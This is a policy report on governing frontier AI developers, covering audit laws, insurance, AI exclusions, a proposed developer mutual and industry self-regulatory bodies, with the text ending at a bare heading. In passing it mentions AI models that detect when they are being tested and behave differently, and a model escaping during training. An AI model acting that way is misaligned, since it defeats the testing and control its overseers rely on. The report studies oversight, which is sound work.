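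The main limitation is that the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which, as in California, largely means following the developer's own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. If a developer doesn't commission an audit or breaks its own framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

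California has started to regulate AI auditors through two complementary measures enacted in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering AI audits. Registration would make auditors easier to find and to remove, but how well it indicates their quality will depend on the standards.

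Virginia ordered a study before setting up a licensing scheme. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, what risks AI poses in the state, whether those risks can be measured, and what the scheme would cost. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to consider licensing and which agency could run it. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study worked as intended.

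On 4 June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft, which would have gone further than Illinois by requiring licensed IVOs to audit large developers twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that CAISI, the federal testing centre, would issue the licences. The draft also aimed to override state AI laws, which the same article says Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called a "non-starter".

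The two sponsors then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*, lists annual outside audits, licensed verifiers, and an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a co-sponsor said the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. Developers would find it harder to escape that test by training a model efficiently. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it is listed as pending there, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

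| Measure | What it does about audits | Who vets the auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly audit of compliance | The developer, under rules on competence and conflicts | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Prepares standards for IVOs and registers AI auditors | The state, through its register | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia's IVO study | Examines whether to create a framework | A state agency, if the commission recommends licensing | Report due November 2026 |
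| Great American AI Act | Would require audits twice a year | CAISI, through licences | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Would require yearly audits | The bill includes licensed verifiers | Pending in House committee |

The federal bill could replace much of this variety. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* says the bill's sponsors want uniform audit standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting a developer comply with the state law if it follows a federal one that requires equally strict audits. One good national audit would be better than several overlapping ones, because each additional auditor could leak secrets. But if Congress overrode state law and set a weaker standard, the public would lose the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

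### What makes an assessment credible

In a White House accord released on 29 September 2026, AI developers committed to bringing in auditors or evaluators to check their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet this commitment with audits of very different quality.

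Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods and independent review of their work. Auditors should disclose their commercial ties before they start, and readers should be suspicious if an auditor helped design the controls it is checking. The report should state what the auditors did not examine, so that customers don't mistake a narrow test for approval of the whole system. She also thinks an audit needs two kinds of expert, because people who understand models may know little about checking a company's internal controls, and vice versa.

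The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more cautious in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) about what even a well-run audit can achieve. It agrees that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Qualifications and disclosure rules don't solve these problems, but a law can at least require auditors to state how uncertain they are, and perhaps which AI Assurance Level their work reached.

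AI assurance is still a young profession, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes it as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The accountants' association ACCA urges policymakers to help build the market's capacity, keep standards compatible across borders, and correct false expectations of what an assessment can show. Some of this is already happening. For example, one joint offering combines a standard security examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

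Many of these recommendations come from people who would profit from them. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai's article discloses, and ACCA's members could win work if audits became compulsory. Their advice on disclosure and conflicts of interest is still sound, and some of it would make their own work harder. Calls for accreditation deserve more suspicion, because strict entry requirements can protect established firms from new competitors as well as the public from bad auditors.

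An auditor can also protect its independence by not depending on its clients. An assessor at Redwood Research, replying to a reader of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten the group's existence. Such a loss would threaten the existence of a commercial firm whose main clients were two or three frontier developers.

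### Separating the auditor from the client

Illinois could fix much of the conflict of interest in its audits without a new bureaucracy. The state already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. It could collect the cost of audits the same way and pay the auditors itself, at a rate that covers the work. Developers would still bear the expense but could no longer use the fee to reward a favorable report.

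Letting the government choose the auditor instead of the company also carries a risk, because officials who dislike a developer could send it a hostile auditor. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that such dislike is possible. A random draw from a list of qualified firms would limit both sides' influence. The developer could object to a firm on narrow grounds, such as poor security or work for a rival, and the agency could add specialists if the firm drawn lacked some expertise. The list could come from a state register, a federal licensing agency or an industry body that certifies auditors, though the industry body would be less independent.

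Auditors would also need a fixed term. A new team might spend most of its first year learning how a frontier developer works, so drawing a new firm every year would waste effort and expose secrets to too many people. Gujarat's limit of three years in a row is a reasonable starting point. If the developer could not dismiss the firm early or reappoint it afterwards, the firm would have little to gain from pleasing the developer.

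## Can insurers make AI companies safer?

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would check AI companies more honestly than independent verification organisations, because an insurer who misjudges a company may have to pay for the damage, while an auditor who does so can usually keep the fee. Its model is American car insurance. Nearly every state requires car owners to insure against the harm they cause, and the insurers who pay those claims fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they prevent crashes.

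Insurers have this incentive only up to the amount they have promised to pay, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would cover. So they could do a lot to help prevent ordinary accidents, but on their own they could do little to prevent the worst ones.

### What an insurer can ask for

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could work for AI agents. An underwriter would ask whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and what went wrong in earlier incidents. Specialists would test the agent on realistic tasks and try to make it misbehave. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. His co-authors include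 staff of other insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most underwriters probably ask much less than this. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, an industry member told Andrews that insurers were considering whether a company has a basic AI policy, controls access to its data and trains its staff. He could not confirm that such questions were standard in underwriting yet.

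An insurer can also attach conditions to a policy, such as keeping detailed logs, and refuse to pay if the company breaks them. It can exclude some risks from coverage. After an accident, it can study the claim and change what it asks of its other customers.

Insurers can use claims from many private accidents to produce public safety advice. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment presumably helped too.

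### What the price can and cannot do

If a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, its losses average $1 million a year. An insurer that covers them in full must charge at least that much, plus its expenses and profit. A safety measure that halves the chance of an accident saves an average of $500,000 a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

Without insurance, the company would gain the whole saving, but with full insurance at a fixed price it would gain nothing, because the insurer would pay for an accident either way. Economists call this weakened incentive moral hazard. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging up to $500,000 less if the company adopts the control. It can also make the company pay the first part of any loss. If that part were $20 million, halving the chance of an accident would save the company $100,000 a year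 even without a discount.

All this depends on the insurer knowing roughly how well the control works and being able to check that the company uses it. For common accidents, the insurer can learn both from experience.

Now suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. The average loss is $100 million a year. But a policy capped at $10 billion covers only a hundredth of the damage, so the insurer's average cost is $1 million a year, the same as for the much smaller accident.

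A control that halved the chance of this catastrophe would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer. If the control cost $5 million, its benefit to the public would far exceed its cost, but a discount based on the insurer's savings would not come close to paying for it. In practice, the insurer would charge more to cover the catastrophe than the smaller accident because it would have to hold a large reserve. But the extra charge would still reflect only the $10 billion the insurer could lose, not the other $990 billion.

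Making developers legally liable for the full trillion would not solve the problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

### Do insurers really act as regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, compared insurers to regulators, because insurers must work out which safety measures are worthwhile, and to courts, because they verify harm and decide who caused it. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, were much more sceptical.

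*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes mixed evidence on whether insurers make companies safer. Insurers have enforced private safety codes, funded research and lobbied for stricter laws. They have also underpriced risks to win customers, failed to work together, and encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. Competition explains much of the bad behaviour. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose the customer to one that doesn't, and if it pays for safety research, its rivals can use the results for free.

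Trout accepts that insurance sometimes increases harm and sometimes reduces it, depending on whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard it creates. He expects insurance to help most when it covers catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Those bystanders cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can, and executives tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen.

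Trout's claim is consistent with the arithmetic above, which showed that the price works worst for catastrophes, because he is describing where insurers could add most and doubts that the existing market will do it. He wants governments to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own. Trout now works for AIUC, but he says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

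### The record of cyber insurance

The record of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, supports the sceptics. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) studied it for lessons about AI and concluded that insurers had largely failed to regulate their customers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarises their findings. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals.

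The market has improved, and insurers now broadly agree on some minimum precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think earlier agreement might have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Even so, insurance covers only 28 percent of the loss from the average breach at insured companies.

Insurers can also make accidents harder to learn from. After a breach, a company and its insurer both want to limit what they owe, so they may prefer lawyers to security engineers and hide findings that a victim could use to prove negligence. An AI insurer might likewise learn why an agent caused harm and have a financial reason to keep quiet. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents.

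### How nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. In 1957 the American nuclear industry faced accidents that could bankrupt any operator, and private insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance with a limit on what operators can owe. It now divides the cost of an accident into layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Rough size |
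|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | All operators together, whoever caused the accident | $13 billion |
| Anything more | The government, as the payer of last resort | No fixed amount |

As Reddy explains in a blog post on AI liability, operators had to buy the maximum available private insurance and promise money for the second layer, which they would pay only after a major accident. Each operator therefore stood to lose money if another ran its plant badly, which was part of the reason the industry began inspecting its own plants.

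Nuclear insurers also judged the danger well, although they had little experience of accidents. According to Trout and colleagues, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, or about once every four years with 100 reactors running. A later study found this was roughly right. A government report of the time put the risk 50 times lower, at one incident in every 20,000 years of running a reactor. The insurers employed engineers who inspected plants, and they would have to pay if their estimate was too low.

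Still, the limit on liability leaves the same gap as the capped policy in the trillion-dollar example. The private insurers have no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, because they pay about $500 million either way. Federal inspectors were also watching the plants throughout, so the plants' safety cannot be credited to insurance alone.

CSIS points out that copying the nuclear scheme would work badly for AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors, all at known sites under a single regulator, and an accident at one damages one area. A defect in a widely used AI model could hurt customers of thousands of businesses at once. The scheme would be hardest to apply to the businesses that use AI. There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, and a government could easily list them.

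### Insurers have started excluding AI

In 2026 many insurers were trying to cover less AI risk. Trout and colleagues estimated in July that more than 90 percent of insurers' existing exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer that covers agents this way probably hasn't inspected them or charged for the risk, so it provides almost no oversight.

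In January, the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. All three define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, an association of insurance agents. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each form.

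| Form | Type of cover it changes | What it excludes if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. If a shop's chatbot falsely accused a customer of theft, either of the first two forms could leave the shop to pay the claim itself. The second form would not affect the shop's coverage if the chatbot's advice injured the customer.

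Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI and applies to policies such as those that protect company directors. CSIS warns that a company could lose its cover just because someone suing it mentioned AI.

Nobody knows how many insurers use these exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. But insurers with permission don't have to use it. AIG, for example, sought it and then said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. A founder of Testudo had predicted that 95 percent would do so immediately, but his company sells insurance to businesses that lose their AI cover.

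Even a business with several insurance policies may find that none of them pays. The law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers are separately narrowing their cover for hacking, professional mistakes, employment disputes and directors' decisions. If an AI hiring tool rejects applicants unfairly and leaks their data, each insurer may argue that another insurer should cover part of the claim.

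When insurers exclude AI accidents from cover, a business must pay for them itself, so it has more reason to be careful. But it also loses an insurer that could have advised it on which precautions work, and it may be unable to compensate victims. CSIS calls this regulation "by withdrawal" and fears that it will discourage businesses from using AI at all. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, sponsored the CSIS study, which recommends licensing them. That recommendation is therefore not neutral, though the study's figures on exclusions are still useful.

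### New policies for AI

Several companies now sell policies that cover AI expressly:

- Munich Re, a German insurer, agrees with a customer on how accurately an AI system should perform and pays if it does worse.
- Armilla covers AI mistakes and some breaches of regulations, up to $25 million for each customer.
- Testudo covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI, including for copyright claims, defamation and injuries.
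- AIUC covers AI agents up to $50 million for each customer, if the customer passes its tests.

These policies involve very different amounts of oversight. Munich Re must study a system before it can promise how well the system will work. Testudo, according to Big I, spares its customers "invasive, time-consuming audits" and relies partly on tracking AI lawsuits. Customers will like this approach, but Testudo can learn little from it about whether a particular business uses AI safely.

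Abraham and Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies, and the two scholars expected a specialised market to develop, as one had for insurance against hacking. They may well be right about ordinary businesses. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and although it succeeded commercially, it did not regulate security well.

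Insurers would find it harder to make frontier developers safer. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion of its own money to settle a copyright case. Testudo refuses to insure companies that develop AI or sell it as a service. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that such companies make poor customers because they are so large that they mostly don't need outside insurance, and because they know far more about their models than any underwriter does.

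A developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored this. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it is a poor overseer because its owner is also its only customer.

### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC has tied its insurance to AIUC-1, a security, safety and reliability standard for businesses that build or use AI agents. To meet the standard, a company must have certain controls and reach set scores in tests that outsiders run every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, whereas ISO 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, will probably change about every five years.

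AIUC-1 is also more specific than ISO 42001. For example, it requires safeguards against hallucination, which is when an agent confidently invents facts. These include safeguards such as citations that users can follow and filters that check answers against reliable material, and certification depends on passing a test. ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucination. It requires a company to define and document how it checks its system, but lets the company choose the method.

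The closest familiar comparison is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how well a company's controls protect things like security and privacy. Many businesses ask for one before trusting a software supplier with their data. A SOC 2 report can show that a supplier limits who reads customer records, but it is not designed to show whether the supplier's AI agent will invent a refund policy. The two checks therefore complement each other, and a business could use much of the same security evidence for both.

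Linking the standard to insurance should discourage AIUC from making it too easy, because the policies would lose money if certified agents kept causing accidents. This incentive is stronger if AIUC bears a good share of the losses itself than if it passes most of them to other insurers. But AIUC also profits when more companies want certificates, and it wrote the comparison of AIUC-1 with rival standards in Trout and colleagues' report. The report discloses this and notes that AIUC-1 is burdensome and changes often.

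AIUC-1 contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so it doesn't address the greatest dangers at a frontier developer. A bank could use it to check whether its customer-service agent would leak account details, but not whether the developer of the agent's model could keep a more powerful model from escaping during training.

### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

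In September 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposed that frontier developers insure one another. Rajiv Dattani wrote it with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist. All three work for AIUC, and they have a commercial interest in the proposal because AIUC sells the standards, tests and underwriting that a new insurer for frontier AI would need.

The insurer they propose would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and lack the expertise to do this job well, and that most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

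A mutual would have some advantages over an ordinary insurer. Its members understand the technology, so they could not easily fool one another. They would also share the bill for an accident, so each would have a reason to keep the others from taking foolish risks. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar argument for sharing liability among frontier developers, and notes that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete fiercely.

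A more obvious problem is that there are very few frontier developers. Suppose five of them each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. To cover expected losses, the mutual would need $500 million a year in premiums, or $100 million from each member. In about 95 years out of 100, nobody would make a claim. But a single accident would consume 20 years of premiums, and could happen in the first year.

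An ordinary insurer avoids this by covering thousands of customers, which keeps the number of claims fairly steady. A mutual with five members could instead collect most of the money after an accident, as the nuclear scheme does. Each member would owe $2 billion, a large sum but one that a company able to raise $81 billion could pay. Having so few members would also give each company a strong reason to check what its rivals are doing, because it might owe a fifth of the damage.

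The mutual is in more danger when several members suffer losses at once. The $2 billion bill is for an accident at one developer while the other four are healthy. But the developers use similar methods, and Trout and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated attacks that work on many companies' models. If the same flaw cost all five members $10 billion each, the total would be $50 billion, with no unaffected member to share it. Investors might also abandon the whole industry just as the members needed to raise money.

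The mutual would therefore need money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors pay in advance and earn a high return, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds can bring in investors who have nothing to do with AI. But they are expensive, and somebody still has to judge the risk before investors will buy them. They provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. Only a government could pay for the very largest disasters, and it could reasonably demand a say in the mutual's rules in return.

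Insurers most often object that there is a lack of past losses. Carpenter (2026) partly answers this in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, pointing out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could, for example, estimate the cost of an AI model shutting down a region's electricity for a week.

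An exercise like this is better at showing how much a disaster would cost than how likely it is. The mutual would also learn almost nothing about the likelihood from a decade without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 99.9 percent. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the chance of avoiding one would still be 99 percent.

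Nuclear insurers made a good estimate of risk from engineering alone, but a reactor design stays much the same for decades, while AI models change every few months. Unlike reactors, AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so the mutual could not simply substitute good test results for a record of accidents.

The mutual could still be useful if it couldn't price the risk of disaster accurately. It could refuse to cover members that kept poor records, and require a model's safeguards to withstand a serious attack before release. Most of the safety improvement would come from these conditions, and members would have a reason to enforce them because they would share the cost of claims.

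Careful developers might decline to join the mutual because they would not want to pay for reckless developers' mistakes, and reckless ones might decline to avoid inspections. Trout admits that a mutual is unlikely to form by itself, so he favours compulsory insurance that a developer could not satisfy with its own captive insurer. Compulsory cover would also give the mutual something like a veto, since a company that could not get insurance could not legally operate. Because the company's competitors would hold this power, a public body would need to hear appeals and check that the mutual was not simply keeping newcomers out.

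### What an insurer owes, and to whom

A review board exists to protect the people in a study, whether or not they could sue. An insurer has a contract with the company, and the insurer's main financial aim is to limit what it must pay. These aims often lead to the same precautions, because the insurer usually pays least when no accident happens. But an insurer can also save money by fighting a valid claim, persuading a victim to accept a small settlement, or excluding the most dangerous activity from the policy.

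The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment shows how an insurer's concerns differ from a review board's. Few of the deceived users could have proved a financial loss, so an insurer would have had little reason to object. A review board would have had to consider the users' consent even if no one filed a claim.

An insurer can accept a danger in return for a higher premium, whereas a university review board cannot let a researcher pay to expose people to an unreasonable risk. But unlike a board, an insurer that wrongly trusted a developer could have to pay the victims, up to the limit of the policy.

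## Can the AI industry regulate itself through its own body?

A mutual insurer would give AI companies a reason to check one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. Companies can also agree on common rules without sharing those costs, through a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members. Some of these organisations work under a public regulator, but the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 would not.

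Other industries have tried self-regulation with and without a public supervisor. The results depended heavily on what a member stood to lose by breaking the rules.

### Brokers, reactors and chemical plants

| Body | What a member risks | Public oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for brokers | Fines, suspension or expulsion, which can end its business | A federal agency supervises the body | Regular enforcement, after a serious failure by its predecessor |
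| INPO, for nuclear operators | A poor score, which other chief executives see and which can raise its insurance costs | A federal agency regulates the same plants | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, with some bad misses |
| Responsible Care, for chemical companies, in its early years | Very little | None of the programme itself | Members cut pollution more slowly than non-members |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and enforces both its rules and federal securities law, according to FINRA (2026). It accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them, so it has less reason to punish members just to raise money. Firms that trade for the public generally have to belong, so expulsion is a serious threat.

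The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It gained much of its power over self-regulators in 1975, when Congress responded to problems they had left unsolved. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress made more of the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change the rules. Cato accurately describes this as a gradual transfer of authority from private bodies to the government.

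Supervision did not prevent a later failure at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which was responsible for both running the Nasdaq market and policing its dealers. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had enforced some rules inadequately and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. It ordered NASD to give people from outside the industry a substantial role in its governance.

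Thirty years later, FINRA wants to loosen that safeguard. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. FINRA argues that NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the old conflict of interest, and that professional staff decide whom to punish. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but brokers still benefit from lenient rules, and the board influences those rules. An AI body could face similar pressure to loosen its safeguards long after the scandal that led to them, and it would need an outside agency able to refuse such changes.

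American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and the staff had misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had made sure the staff at Three Mile Island learned from it.

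INPO now circulates such lessons throughout the industry. About every two years, it also sends a team that includes engineers from other companies to inspect each plant and score it from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the scores from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the operators' mutual insurer uses them in setting premiums.

Even so, INPO has relied on a public regulator when a company ignored it. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's response was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

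In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times. By the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal rules also became stricter and operators lost money whenever a reactor stopped. INPO also missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid. INPO and federal inspectors had both overlooked it.

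The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in the 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association required its members to follow codes on issues such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But companies assessed themselves, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

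King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used a federal register of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. After adjusting for the size of each plant and the type of chemicals it made, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They suggested that some companies were using the programme's good name as cover, since nobody punished them for doing little.

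Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that the programme raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent relative to similar plants. Yet the same two economists found that it substantially reduced accidents. One likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may be quite good at helping one another avoid disasters that would hurt them.

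In the 2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems, which companies had previously been able to vouch for themselves. Certification shows that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but such a company can still pollute heavily. King and Lenox's data end well before the change, so their result cannot settle how well the certified programme works.

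An AI body would resemble INPO in that a disaster at one frontier developer could bring strict laws or a loss of public trust for all of them. But when INPO began, most American electricity companies were monopolies in their own areas, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and can benefit from a rival's scandal.

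### From a forum to a standards authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 members agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs, according to an article in Lawfare. But the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, so a member could ignore its recommendations or leave. For this reason, the article argues for turning this kind of cooperation into a federally supervised self-regulator.

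On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body that would receive frontier models up to 30 days before release and test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to deploy their models in the United States.

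Hassabis modeled his proposed body on FINRA. He expected most of its money to come from the industry, because testing would need expensive computers and excellent staff. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. INPO has never had that power.

The White House was soon considering a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal. Officials also drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration.

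According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This gave the three companies unusual influence over rules that might later apply to their competitors.

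The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body even before Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

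The proposed authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the developers' existing promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre, CAISI, lacked the resources to keep up, and they wanted additional tests. They had not settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

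Membership was just as unsettled. 李 reports that the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though they could be added later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks for deciding which models qualified, so its founders would have a say in which of their competitors had to be assessed.

The people under discussion for its leadership included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who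 advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise that few others have, but also conflicts of interest. Barnes might help set the qualifications for auditors while METR was seeking audit work. Christiano would have ties to a developer, to its private overseer and to the government's testers.

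The plan's biggest gap was enforcement. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. The companies had borrowed FINRA's structure but left out the SEC and the law that makes brokers join, so their plan is closer to Responsible Care with certified auditors.

### The White House Accord

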